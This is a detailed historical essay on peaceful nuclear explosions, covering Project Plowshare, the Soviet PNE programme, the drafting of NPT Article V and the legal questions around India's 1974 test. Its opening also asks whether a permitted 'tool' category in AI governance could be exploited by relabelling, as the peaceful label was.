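# Peaceful nuclear explosions, India's 1974 test, and whether a permitted "tool" category in AI could be misused the same way

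## What is a peaceful nuclear explosion, and did it ever prove useful?

A peaceful nuclear explosion (PNE) is one that its owner says serves a civil purpose, such as digging a canal or freeing natural gas from rock. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran large PNE programmes during the Cold War. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars most countries from having nuclear explosives of any kind, but offers them the benefits of peaceful explosions as a service. In May 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert. Its government called the test peaceful and said it had broken no promise. This argument had some merit, because India's undertakings to the foreign governments that had helped with its reactor referred to peaceful purposes, and both superpowers had been treating nuclear explosions as a possible branch of civil engineering.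 Many other governments nevertheless considered the device a bomb.

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence draw a similar line, permitting AI systems that serve as "tools" and forbidding more dangerous ones. This would give developers a reason to call a forbidden system a tool. Whether the nuclear history helps us understand that problem depends partly on what counted as a peaceful nuclear explosion and whether anyone had an honest reason to want one.

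### Fission, plutonium and the treaty bargain

A fission device gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Reactor operators hold this chain reaction at a steady rate. In a weapon, conventional high explosive drives the material together, and the reaction runs through it in about a millionth of a second before the device blows apart. Engineers measure the energy released in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. A thermonuclear device uses a fission explosion to trigger the fusion of light nuclei, and can yield megatons, or thousands of kilotons.

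Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238, the common kind of uranium, captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. The plutonium stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste until someone dissolves the used fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. A country with a reactor and a reprocessing plant can therefore produce explosive material, even if it built both for research or electricity, and a few kilograms are enough for one device. Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, makes this easier. It slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium and the country doesn't need an enrichment plant.

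Safeguards are the accounting and inspection meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to a forbidden use. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare an operator's records with what they count and measure themselves. They can report a problem, but they cannot physically stop a government from taking its plutonium elsewhere.

Under the NPT, non-nuclear-weapon states (those that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967) give up nuclear explosives and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology, help in acquiring it, and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a Soviet diplomat who took part in the talks, describes how the Mexican delegate, Jorge Castañeda, pressed for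 a legal duty to assist. Castañeda argued that countries that gave up certain experiments should in fairness receive the scientific benefits of those experiments. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called the resulting concessions a "ransom" for signatures. Article V extended the promise of help to peaceful nuclear explosions.

### Why engineers wanted a nuclear explosive

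Most of the enthusiasm for peaceful nuclear explosions came from how much energy a nuclear device holds in a small space. Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, notes that a 25-kiloton device fits down a borehole less than a metre wide, while the same energy in TNT would require excavating a spherical chamber 30 metres across.

Nuclear explosives also looked cheap. In 1964 the AEC published a schedule of projected charges that listed a two-megaton explosion at $600,000, or 30 cents per ton of TNT equivalent, well under one per cent of the cost of chemical explosives. The price rose far more slowly than the yield, so the largest explosions seemed the best value. But the AEC's price covered only the nuclear materials, assembling the device, and arming and firing it. Shaker notes that safety studies, site preparation, transport and placing the device underground were all extra,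 and that these costs were not small for a customer.

Thermonuclear designs were expected to be cheaper still for a given yield, and cleaner. Their fuel, deuterium and lithium, costs relatively little. Nordyke (1998) explains in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* that fusion leaves almost no long-lived radioactive products. The fission trigger does leave them, so much of the design work on both sides went into minimizing the trigger's share of the yield.

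Engineers could use the energy in two ways. In a cratering explosion, they bury the device shallowly enough for the blast to throw out the rock above it. The crater might serve as a harbour or a reservoir, and a row of devices might dig a stretch of canal. In a contained explosion, they bury the device too deep for the blast to break through the surface, so it leaves an underground cavity. The cavity can stay open for years in salt, but in most other rock its roof collapses and forms a tall "chimney" of rubble. Fractures extend far into the surrounding rock, and trapped oil or gas can flow through them.

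A cratering explosion nearly always releases some radioactivity into the air, while a contained one does not if it works as planned. The difference mattered legally as well as for health, because the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear explosions only if no radioactive debris spread outside the territory of the state that set them off.

### Plowshare

The AEC, the agency then responsible for American nuclear weapons, set up Project Plowshare in 1957. The name comes from the biblical verse about beating swords into plowshares. The project's most prominent advocate was the physicist Edward Teller, of the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, officials saw from the start that the close similarity between industrial and military designs was a problem, so the AEC ran the civil programme under Secret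 classification.

At a Geneva conference in September 1958, the chief Soviet delegate, Vasiliy Emelyanov, attacked Plowshare as a "cover" for continuing bomb tests. People have suspected that the peaceful label might hide a military purpose for about as long as the label has existed. Less than seven years after the conference, the Soviet Union had its own programme.

Between December 1961 and May 1973 the United States carried out 27 Plowshare tests with 35 separate detonations. The Department of Energy lists 15 of the 27 as device-development experiments, so more than half the tests were meant to improve the explosives and their use rather than to try them on a civil job. All but four of the tests took place at the Nevada Test Site.

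The first projects were for excavation. Livermore's scientists planned to blast a harbour out of the Alaskan coast, a scheme the AEC dropped in 1962, and then turned to a sea-level canal to replace the one at Panama. One estimate for that route called for about 250 explosions with a total yield of 120 megatons. One of the much smaller trial shots, Schooner, on 8 December 1968, was meant to show how hard rock behaves when a device throws it out of the ground. Shaker puts its yield at 35 kilotons, while Nordyke and the Department of Energy both give 30. The device, buried 111 metres down, made its crater, but it also released so much radioactivity that sampling stations in Canada detected it.

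On a plain reading of the 1963 treaty, that was a breach. The AEC preferred to count debris abroad only if there was enough of it to prove that a recent test had taken place. The Canadian government seems not to have objected to Schooner. When it did report American debris, from a weapons test in December 1970, Keeny's *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau* remarked that only the Soviet government had officially raised such a matter before. Seaborg knew the legal position was weak. His 1969 *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission* recommended more money for excavation to President Nixon and noted that the work might violate the treaty. Digging an actual canal, with hundreds of explosions in a small country, would have required a change to the treaty.

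Gas production was a more promising use. Much natural gas sits in rock so tight that it barely flows to a well, and the chimney of broken rock left by a nuclear explosion should let it flow more easily. Energy companies shared the cost of three trials. Gasbuggy, a 29-kiloton explosion in New Mexico in December 1967, left a chimney 335 feet high, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* reports that gas came out six to eight times faster than before. Rulison followed in Colorado in 1969. The last Plowshare test was Rio Blanco, also in Colorado, in May 1973, when engineers fired three 33-kiloton devices at once, one above another in a single hole.

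The explosions worked as the engineers had predicted, but the gas came up containing tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen. Livermore designed an explosive less than 20 centimetres across that produced very little tritium, and by Nordyke's account the projected dose to the public fell below one per cent of natural background radiation. That did little to win over customers, who could buy gas with no tritium in it. The finances were a bigger problem. By 1974 the three projects had cost about $82 million, and officials estimated that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 per cent of that.

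### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union carried out far more peaceful nuclear explosions than the United States. Timerbaev counts 124 between 1965 and 1988. Nordyke, a former head of an arms-control centre at Livermore and the fullest source in English, counts 122, using about 128 explosives, and leaves out trials of new devices at the weapons test sites. Part of the difference may come from how a single explosion is defined. Norris and Cochran, in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, cite an American and Russian rule that counts several devices as one test if they are fired within a tenth of a second, inside a circle two kilometres wide.

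The largest group in Nordyke's count, 39 explosions, was used to map the rock down to 200 or 300 kilometres. Geologists fired them in long lines across the country and recorded the shock waves on hundreds of seismometers. Another 25 made storage cavities in salt, 21 were for oil and gas stimulation, and only ten were for cratering, the use most discussed early on.

The first was Chagan, in January 1965. Engineers placed a 140-kiloton device 178 metres under a dry riverbed at the edge of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, hoping to make a reservoir for an arid region. The explosion left a crater 408 metres across and 100 metres deep. Its raised lip dammed the river, and the spring melt filled it. Decades later local people were still watering cattle there. But about a fifth of the radioactivity had escaped into the air, and American and Japanese monitors found debris over Japan. Several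 days after the shot, the dose rate on the lip was 20 to 30 roentgens an hour, so anyone who stayed there for a day would probably have received a fatal dose. Soviet planners had spoken of needing more than 50 such reservoirs. They carried out another small cratering shot that year and tried a few unsuccessful variations on the idea, but never built the planned reservoirs.

A plan for a canal to carry northern river water towards the Caspian Sea was also abandoned. In the 1971 Taiga test, three 15-kiloton devices with much smaller fission triggers opened a trench 700 metres long, but the wet soil slumped, leaving the trench only 10 to 15 metres deep. Sweden and the United States detected the debris and protested. The full canal would have required several hundred explosives.

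Defenders of peaceful nuclear explosions like to cite their use against gas-well fires, and it is a good example. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan. It burned for almost three years and wasted more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, enough to supply a city the size of St Petersburg. Every ordinary method failed. In 1966 engineers drilled a slanting hole to within about 35 metres of the runaway well, at a depth of some 1,500 metres, and fired a 30-kiloton device in it. The shock squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later. The method worked on three more wells and failed on a fifth, in 1981, perhaps because the engineers had misjudged where the well ran. The Russian atomic ministry reports no radioactivity above background at the surface after any of the five explosions.

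At other sites, problems appeared later. At the Osinskii oil field near Perm, two explosions in 1969 raised output by more than half. By 1978 radioactive caesium and strontium were appearing in nearby wells, and over the next decade the contamination spread to about 65 of them. Regional refineries refused the oil, which the ministry confirms. Near Astrakhan, 15 explosions in the early 1980s made cavities for gas condensate, a valuable liquid that was so corrosive in this field that storing it in steel tanks was very expensive. Operators used seven of the cavities for storage. Six empty ones began to close under the pressure of the surrounding salt, and water entered five of those, where it could dissolve the radioactive residue on the floor. In 1978 Kraton-3, an explosion for seismic surveying in Siberia, blew out its seal and sent radioactive gas and steam 150 kilometres over forest and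 tundra.

Almost all the favourable figures come from the ministry that carried out the explosions, and the one case with a dissenting witness gives some reason to doubt them. In 1979 engineers fired a small device in a Ukrainian coal mine to relieve the stresses that caused deadly bursts of gas and rock. Official reports describe a sharp fall in these bursts, but the mine's director later told journalists that there had been essentially no benefit. Nobody had told the people living nearby about the explosion, and the method was never tried again.

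Some of the explosions may not have been civil. Soviet officials described three on the Mangyshlak plateau in 1969 and 1970 as experiments with a new kind of reservoir, but unconfirmed Russian press reports say the military was looking for a place to test megaton weapons. Nordyke finds that consistent with the history, because the Soviet Union needed such a site at the time and soon opened one elsewhere. He has similar doubts about seven explosions in salt at Azgir, north of the Caspian. The ministry never gave a purpose for them, and in four cases the engineers fired two or three devices together in one hole, as weapon testers often did. He offers this as an inference, and other explanations are possible. Still, a specialist with access to yields, depths and dates could not tell twenty years later whether the explosions were civil or military.

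### Why both programmes ended

Plowshare lost commercial and public support at about the same time. Commercial gas stimulation would have required nuclear explosions in hundreds of wells over several decades, and companies that had been willing to pay for one experiment did not want to face that. Colorado officials objected to the tritium. Meanwhile, engineers were improving hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid and needs no nuclear device. Plowshare's budget fell from $13.7 million in 1970 to about $1 million in 1977. Nordyke and Livermore date the program's formal end to 1977, while the Department of Energy dates it to 1975. The *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* describes gas stimulation as technically feasible but economically uncertain, and large-scale excavation as unproven both technically and economically. Gerald Johnson, who had directed the work at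 Livermore, later said he saw no practical economic use for peaceful nuclear explosions in the United States, then or in the foreseeable future.

The Soviet programme did not have to persuade the public until the late 1980s, which is probably the main reason it lasted so much longer. It ended for diplomatic reasons in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev halted nuclear weapons tests and included peaceful explosions in the moratorium. Demand was already patchy by then. Two deep explosions in the 1970s had created disposal wells for chemical waste that no other known method could handle, and one of the wells eventually took 23 million cubic metres. Nordyke considers this a highly successful application and finds it curious that no factory asked for another. In 1991 a private Russian company called Chetek tried to revive the business by offering to vaporise chemical weapons in nuclear explosions under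 the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It failed to get permission for a demonstration and disappeared within about two years.

Defenders could still make a case for contained explosions, which complied with the 1963 treaty as long as they did not leak. They argued that these explosions could reach oil and gas that no other method then available could, and this argument gained force with the energy crisis of the 1970s. At one Siberian field, output from a test well rose from at most 5,000 cubic metres of gas a day to more than 100,000, and Soviet accountants valued the whole project at 100 million roubles. The ministry also credits the seismic lines with confirming about twenty gas deposits. Even if these claims are heavily discounted because of their source, it is hard to call all of this a sham. It seems fair to conclude that PNEs solved a handful of awkward problems, sometimes very well,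 but caused contamination that their builders tended to understate, and that cheaper methods or public refusal ruled out nearly every other use.

That verdict was much harder to reach in the spring of 1974. Rio Blanco, the last American peaceful nuclear explosion, had taken place only a year and a day before India's test, and the Soviet Union carried out several more later in 1974. *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, an article from an Indian journal's archives, said the technology was still under development after two decades of effort, and that some people exaggerated its promise while others unduly played it down. Shaker records that when the members of the NPT met in 1975 to review the treaty, very few delegations were ready to rule out benefits from the technology altogether.

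## What did the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbid, and what did Article V promise?

When governments negotiated the NPT between 1966 and 1968, nobody knew whether peaceful nuclear explosions would ever be economical. The governments had to decide who could own a device that might become a valuable engineering tool and could already serve as a bomb. They agreed that only the nuclear powers could own it, and that those powers would supply its benefits to the other parties.

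### The ban and the promise

Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", or control of them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Article II bars the non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring such weapons or devices, and from seeking help to make them. The words "other nuclear explosive devices" were included to cover explosives intended for peaceful use. The treaty does not define a weapon or an explosive device, and it contains no test of the owner's intent.

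Two other articles use the same phrase to the same effect. Article III requires safeguards to stop nuclear energy from being diverted from peaceful use to weapons or other explosive devices, so it treats a charge for digging a canal the same way as a warhead. Article IX recognises as nuclear powers only countries that had exploded either kind of device before 1 January 1967, so a country that set off its first declared PNE after that date could not become a recognised nuclear power by doing so.

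This amounts to a capability-based definition, which sorts things by what they can do. India and Brazil wanted something close to a purpose-based definition, which would have sorted things by their owner's stated purpose.

Article V is a single paragraph, and much of its wording limits the promise. Every party undertakes to "take appropriate measures" so that the benefits reach the non-nuclear-weapon states, which is weaker than a duty to carry out a project for them, such as excavating a harbour. The article refers to "potential" benefits from "any" peaceful applications, so the drafters allowed for the possibility that there would be none. Only parties to the treaty can claim the benefits, and a supplier must treat them without discrimination, but under this article it has no obligation to a country that stays out, as India did.

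The work must take place under international observation. Article I forbids the supplier to hand over the device or control of it, so the supplier's own people must bring it, place it and fire it, and the customer gets the resulting excavation. The price of the device must be as low as possible and exclude research and development, so customers do not help pay for decades of American or Soviet laboratory work. Article V does not cover safety studies or site preparation, which the AEC's price list had also left out.

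A country can apply through an international body on which non-nuclear-weapon states are adequately represented, once governments conclude a special agreement setting the terms. Negotiations on that agreement were to begin "as soon as possible" after the treaty came into force, but the treaty set no deadline for finishing them. The country can instead make a bilateral agreement with one of the nuclear powers.

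### How the promise got into the treaty

The rival drafts that the superpowers put forward in 1965 and 1966 did not mention peaceful explosions. Their main dispute was whether NATO allies could share control of American weapons. The treaty took shape in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which the American and Soviet delegations chaired together and in which eight non-aligned countries also had seats. In July 1966 the American side prepared a compromise text to try out privately on the Soviet delegate, Roshchin. That text, which Timerbaev reproduces, also deals only with nuclear weapons.

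Adrian Fisher, the American official who held those private talks, met Roshchin again on 8 August. The next day, in open session, he asked for a treaty that also covered peaceful explosives.

By the following spring the American government had an offer to go with the ban. On 21 March 1967 William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, listed five principles, which the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1967) gives in full:

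- If peaceful explosions that the 1963 test ban allowed ever proved feasible, technically and economically, the nuclear powers would provide them as a service, keeping custody of the device and letting international observers watch.
- Countries could apply through an international body, perhaps the IAEA, which might consider whether a project was feasible and safe and which requests should come first.
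- Customers would pay as little as possible, and nothing for research and development.
- Members of the Limited Test Ban Treaty would consult one another about any amendment that a worthwhile project required.
- The nuclear powers would work out the detailed conditions in full consultation with the non-nuclear-weapon states.

Foster said the international body was meant to make clear that the nuclear powers would not refuse a customer for extraneous reasons. Roshchin had already told the committee that the conditions for peaceful nuclear explosions belonged in a separate agreement, and Foster accepted that.

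On 24 August 1967 the superpowers tabled identical drafts of the treaty. The drafts extended the ban to peaceful devices for the first time, but put the promise of a service in the preamble, as a non-binding declaration of intent. Only a minority of the committee thought this was enough. The Mexican delegate, Alfonso García Robles, had argued in March that the peaceful uses of nuclear energy belonged in an article, and on 19 September his delegation proposed one on peaceful explosions that drew on Foster's principles and the August preamble. The superpowers followed it closely in their drafts of 18 January 1968, the first to contain an Article V. Sweden proposed formal amendments in February, but the joint draft of 11 March left the article unchanged.

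When the General Assembly took up the treaty that spring, Mexico, working with Colombia and Chile, persuaded the superpowers to strengthen the wording. Under the January text, the parties had only to "cooperate" so that benefits would reach the others, but the final text requires them to take measures. It also added the international observation and the duty to start negotiations, and it made the international body the main route instead of bilateral agreements, which it kept as an additional option.

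The final text of Article V omitted Foster's principle about amending the test ban. This was a serious gap because, without an amendment, a customer under Article V could realistically hope only for a contained explosion, while most of the interest had been in excavation projects.

### One technology under two names

The United States argued for banning nuclear explosives regardless of purpose, first on technical grounds. Fisher told the committee in August 1966 that a device built for peaceful purposes could serve as a weapon or be easily adapted into one. He called the technology of making such devices "essentially indistinguishable" from that of making weapons, so a state that developed nuclear explosives for any reason would also gain the ability to make weapons. The General Assembly had asked for a treaty without loopholes, and Foster argued in March 1967 that letting countries own peaceful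 devices would create one large enough to make the treaty illusory.

Foster remarked that no delegation had disputed the technical facts, and the committee's records largely support this. García Robles said that every expert Mexico could consult agreed, as did the specialists who had met informally with members of the committee a few days before. In the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Second Meeting* (1967), Alva Myrdal, who spoke for neutral Sweden, took it as "indisputable" that any nuclear explosive device might be used as a weapon. She said the only important difference was where and how someone applied the charge. Winkler, the delegate of Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, agreed. In the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting* (1967), he said that a state that manufactures nuclear explosives manufactures nuclear weapons "whether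 wittingly or not", and that other countries will react to it in the same way whatever it intends.

Mexico had just had this argument within Latin America, whose governments adopted the Treaty of Tlatelolco in February 1967. The treaty bans nuclear weapons from the region. García Robles, who had chaired the drafting, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that an earlier version had defined a nuclear weapon partly by its owner's intention. The drafters removed that element, and he believed this would make it impossible to test a weapon under the pretext of a peaceful explosion. But Article 18 of the treaty says that members may carry out peaceful explosions, even with devices similar to those in weapons, as long as they respect the treaty's other articles. Brazil and Mexico never agreed on what that meant. Brazil read it as permission to carry out such explosions, while Mexico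 held that it allowed none until someone invented a peaceful device that was not also a weapon.

The two delegations argued about this in front of the other non-aligned countries on 1 November 1967. *25th Meeting of Non-Aligned Group with Discussion on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1967), a secret Indian account now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records the discussion. Jorge Castañeda, García Robles's successor, described a peaceful device as a "canister" about three feet across and six feet long. He conceded that it had a different shape and casing from a weapon and lacked some features a weapon needs, but said it was still no different from a bomb. Colonel Boman of Sweden agreed and pointed out that an army could use such canisters as nuclear mines.

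This exchange is probably the best test of the American claim, because the people in it had no American programme to protect. The claim holds, with a small correction. A charge that engineers lower down a borehole does not have to withstand a missile flight, so it is not identical to a warhead. But the missing features affect how easily someone could deliver the device, not whether it would destroy a city. The cleaner designs that both superpowers developed for civil work did not change this. García Robles had allowed for the possibility that experts would one day be able to tell a peaceful explosive from a warlike one, but they still cannot.

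Canals and dams were the projects that attracted the most interest in 1966, and Fisher also told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that only highly sophisticated thermonuclear devices were clean and cheap enough to make them feasible. Even the United States, after years of study, had not yet demonstrated an application that was both technically sound and economic. A newcomer would find it far harder, he argued, so the world could hardly accept that a newcomer's purposes were only peaceful.

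That is an inference about motive, and it is less certain than the technical claim. The inference is strongest for excavation. Putting out the gas fire at Urtabulak took one contained explosion, which is much less demanding than digging a canal. Even so, no sensible government would build a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a bomb laboratory to put out one burning well. The Polish delegate, Blusztajn, estimated the cost of the alternative at $5,000 million to $6,000 million over ten years, but his figure was for a modest nuclear arsenal with rockets and perhaps one or two submarines, so it is a poor guide to what a few civil devices would cost.

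Winkler compared the arrangement to importing earth-moving machinery. A country with a large construction project usually imports its excavators, and nobody calls that discrimination. He acknowledged that the comparison did not quite hold, because a country that imports excavators can later decide to build its own, while the treaty would take that choice away. India and Brazil cared a great deal about that choice, but for Winkler the political danger of more nuclear states settled the question.

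### "A super-commercial monopoly"

In March 1967 the Indian government told Parliament that the treaty must not discriminate or hinder peaceful nuclear technology in developing countries, which greatly needed it. After the superpowers submitted their drafts in August, the Indian delegate, V. C. Trivedi, applied this position to nuclear explosions in a speech recorded in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967).

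Trivedi said the old drafts, whatever their faults, had covered only weapons. He objected that the new ones would deny a peaceful technology to countries without nuclear weapons, while the proposed service would give the nuclear powers a "super-commercial monopoly" of it. He wanted every reference to peaceful devices deleted. In return, India would accept international regulation to ensure that nobody made or stockpiled weapons while developing peaceful explosives, provided the same system applied to all countries. He said the plants that mattered were those that enrich uranium and those that separate plutonium chemically. India would also agree to wider inspection if others wanted it, again provided it covered everyone.

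Both sides relied on General Assembly Resolution 2028 of 1965. Foster quoted its demand for a treaty with no loopholes. Trivedi preferred its next principle, an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear countries, which he thought the August drafts had ignored. He could also point to loopholes that troubled the superpowers less. China would not sign, he said, and it was on record as favouring the spread of nuclear weapons to revolutionary peoples.

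He did not try to show that a peaceful device was technically different from a weapon, and in a way his argument was stronger without that claim. If a peaceful device is a bomb, then an American or Soviet peaceful device is a bomb too. The treaty let both governments keep making them, for digging or for war, without foreign inspectors. The American premise supports banning peaceful explosives for every state just as well as it supports banning them for most. The justification for the difference was a judgement, unrelated to engineering, that more nuclear states would be more dangerous than the existing ones.

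India's remedy is harder to defend. Safeguards work by giving other governments time to react when material goes missing. Turning a reactor's used fuel into a weapon takes months of conspicuous work, so a warning is useful. A government with a finished explosive in a guarded store would need almost no time to use it as a weapon. Castañeda gave this answer in November, when he said that no system of controls, however elaborate, could prevent the misuse of the canister. India also risked little by making its offer, because the offer was conditional. India was running its own plutonium-separation plant by then, but it would have had to open the plant to inspection only if the nuclear powers opened theirs. Trivedi acknowledged that the scope of control would depend on what those powers would accept for themselves.

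Trivedi resented the suggestion that India objected because it wanted a bomb. In the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), he called it "insidious and mischievous" and said that India's policy against nuclear weapons had not changed even after China exploded a thermonuclear device that month. *NPT@50*, a later account from the Indian defence institute IDSA, dates the delegation's new line in Geneva to after China's first test in 1964 and a clamour within India for a bomb. The security worry was genuine, and Trivedi spoke about it at greater length than about canals. None of this proves that the civil argument was a pretext, but a country in India's position had a reason to keep the option of a nuclear explosive open whether or not it ever wanted to use one for excavation.

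Brazil's motives are easier to see, because its cabinet discussed them in secret and the minutes survive. Publicly, Brazil renounced nuclear weapons but reserved the right to explosions for civilian objectives, according to a chronology in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. On 4 October 1967 the president, Artur da Costa e Silva, met his ministers and military chiefs to settle a national nuclear policy. The archive's *Minutes of the Fortieth Session of the Brazilian National Security Council* (1967) show them debating whether the policy document should include the words "for peaceful purposes", a limitation the minister of the interior wanted to remove.

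The foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, wanted it included. He said that secret papers leak and that other governments would compare Brazil's intentions with its speeches. He agreed with the army minister that in an emergency Brazil could use whatever it already had, and he thought that emphasizing peaceful use would give the country cover. The president sided with him and said that Brazil's treaty commitments did not stop it from building devices that could explode. He added that they should not call such a thing a bomb, a sentence that is in the Portuguese original but is missing from the English translation.

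This is an unusually plain case of relabelling, which means placing a forbidden thing in a permitted category by changing its name or declared purpose but not what it can do. The ministers were only talking, however. Brazil had no explosive and no means of making one soon, and the minutes do not describe a weapons programme. The civil interest was also real, as the same policy papers included instructions for diplomats to look for partners in projects such as linking Brazil's river basins. The ministers seem to have wanted both the engineering and the military option, and the peaceful label let them pursue both.

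Four weeks later the Brazilian delegate, Azeredo da Silveira, told the non-aligned group that developing countries should have peaceful explosives under proper regulation. He cited an estimate in that day's *New York Herald Tribune*, by an expert from a Las Vegas company, that the United States alone would need about 1,000 peaceful explosions to reach its buried resources. If so, he argued, one could imagine how many poorer countries would need. Castañeda replied that in the American case a government that already had nuclear weapons would keep control of the device, and a private company would take over only after the site had cooled.

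Plowshare's American promoters had done much to create this demand. They were advertising to the world a technology that Washington was asking other governments to give up. Myrdal had also found evidence in the American press that 25 firms were working on a plan to melt oil out of shale with a deep nuclear blast. *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics* (Barletta, 2001) treats the peaceful nuclear explosive as a case of experts spreading a dangerous idea from country to country, and the quotations in Geneva fit that description.

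Myrdal made the most serious attempt to meet the complaint about fairness. In June 1967 she said that, as far as she could see, nobody had argued for independent manufacture for its own sake. (Trivedi and Silveira both came close to doing so later that year.) In her view, countries wanted to use explosions on equal terms, so the NPT could ban manufacture and governments could deal with use elsewhere. She proposed a treaty prohibiting all nuclear explosions except peaceful ones licensed by an international body. The nuclear powers would keep the devices but would also need a licence, even for digging on their own territory. She also suggested committing devices to a common pool for the international body to allocate.

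The plan would have removed much of the discrimination that India objected to while preventing more countries from acquiring the devices. But it depended on a comprehensive test ban, which the nuclear powers were not ready to accept. The committee adopted half of her plan, the ban on manufacture, and Article V provided a service that the nuclear powers would run largely as they chose.

### What became of the promise

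The IAEA was already preparing for peaceful explosions when the treaty came into force in March 1970. A conference of non-nuclear-weapon states had discussed them in Geneva in 1968, and by November 1969 the United Nations' *First Committee, 1692nd Meeting* (1969) had on its agenda an international service for such explosions within the Agency. Spinrad, who directed the Agency's division of nuclear power and reactors, reviewed the prospects for it in *Possibilities for Peaceful Nuclear Explosives*. He thought the benefits could be dramatic if the uses became possible, but found it odd that the field had a university textbook before anyone had begun to exploit it.

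Technical panels met in Vienna in 1970, 1971 and 1972, and again in 1975 and 1976. In 1972 the Agency's governors approved guidelines for observing an explosion, so that observers could check that no device, or control over one, had changed hands. In June 1975 the governors set up an advisory group on peaceful explosions. The group held five sessions, the last in August 1977, and produced a long report on the technology and the Agency's part in it.

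The special agreement made much less progress. When the parties reviewed the treaty in May 1975, their final declaration named the IAEA as the international body referred to in Article V. It then urged the Agency to speed up its study of the legal issues and to begin considering what the special agreement should contain. By then the treaty had been in force for five years, and a year had passed since India's test. The nuclear powers can fairly be faulted for this delay, because their duty to start negotiating did not depend on whether the technology proved worthwhile, as their duty to provide a service did.

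Few countries were in a position to supply peaceful nuclear explosives. Britain had doubted during the negotiations that it would ever enter the field. France and China had not joined the treaty. The Soviet Union said nothing about its own projects until 1969 and used its explosives at home. The United States was losing interest.

There were also few potential customers. Egypt presented the Agency's experts with a scheme to cut a channel from the Mediterranean to the Qattara Depression, a desert basin far below sea level, and generate electricity from the falling water. Venezuela described a canal between the Orinoco and the Rio Negro. When asked how the canal would comply with the 1963 test ban, its speaker suggested that the neighbouring states would have to agree. Neither country had asked the IAEA for help by the early 1970s, though Venezuela planned to write to the US Army Corps of Engineers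 without specifically mentioning nuclear explosives. Madagascar came closest to a formal application, but its representative did not attend the meeting.

Trivedi feared that the nuclear powers would have a monopoly, but none of them ever carried out an explosion for another country under Article V. Later review conferences and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 overtook the article.

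## Did India's agreements with Canada and the United States allow a peaceful explosion?

The NPT's ban on nuclear explosive devices did not bind India, which never joined the treaty. India had signed the 1963 test ban, but a contained underground explosion would not violate it. A defence of the test in the file of India's ambassador in Washington (Kaul, 1975) rests partly on this point.

*The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (National Security Archive, 2011), a collection of declassified American documents, traces the plutonium in India's 1974 device to CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. Canada supplied the reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India had promised both countries that it would use their help for peaceful purposes, so the legal question is whether "peaceful purposes" could include a nuclear explosion.

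### The reactor and the heavy water

Canada provided the CIRUS reactor as aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth scheme for developing countries in Asia. Under the agreement, signed on 28 April 1956, Canada would pay the external costs of designing and building the reactor and train Indian staff, while India would provide the site, labour and local materials. According to the summary in NonPro Archive's *Agreement on the Canada-India Colombo Plan Atomic Reactor Project* (1956), India would use the reactor for "peaceful purposes only". American intelligence analysts later took this promise to cover the reactor's products too, and therefore its plutonium.

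Canada must have known that CIRUS could produce plutonium. According to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a critical account of Canadian reactor sales, Canada modelled CIRUS on its own 40-megawatt NRX reactor at Chalk River, which it had built to produce plutonium for the American weapons programme. CIRUS cost about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million.

The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water. Minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission record its approval of the last 11 tons. The commissioners decided that the sale was in the interest of American national security. Under the contract, India could use the heavy water only "in connection with research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The clause, which the State Department (1970) quoted in a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi, also banned India from reselling the water.

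That telegram dates the contract to 16 March 1960, but a legal annex to Sisco (1972), a State Department briefing titled *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*, dates it to 16 March 1956. One of the years is probably a mistake, and 1956 looks more likely to be right because the Commission approved the sale in the mid-1950s.

Neither supplier had obtained a definition of peaceful purposes or a right to regular inspections, and India kept the plutonium. The heavy water clause, as American officials quoted it, restricted the use of the water but did not mention plutonium, so Washington had to argue that the restriction also covered whatever the reactor made using the water. The lack of inspection was less careless than it now looks because, as Dawn points out, IAEA safeguards did not exist when Canada sold the reactor, and the Agency dates only from 1957.

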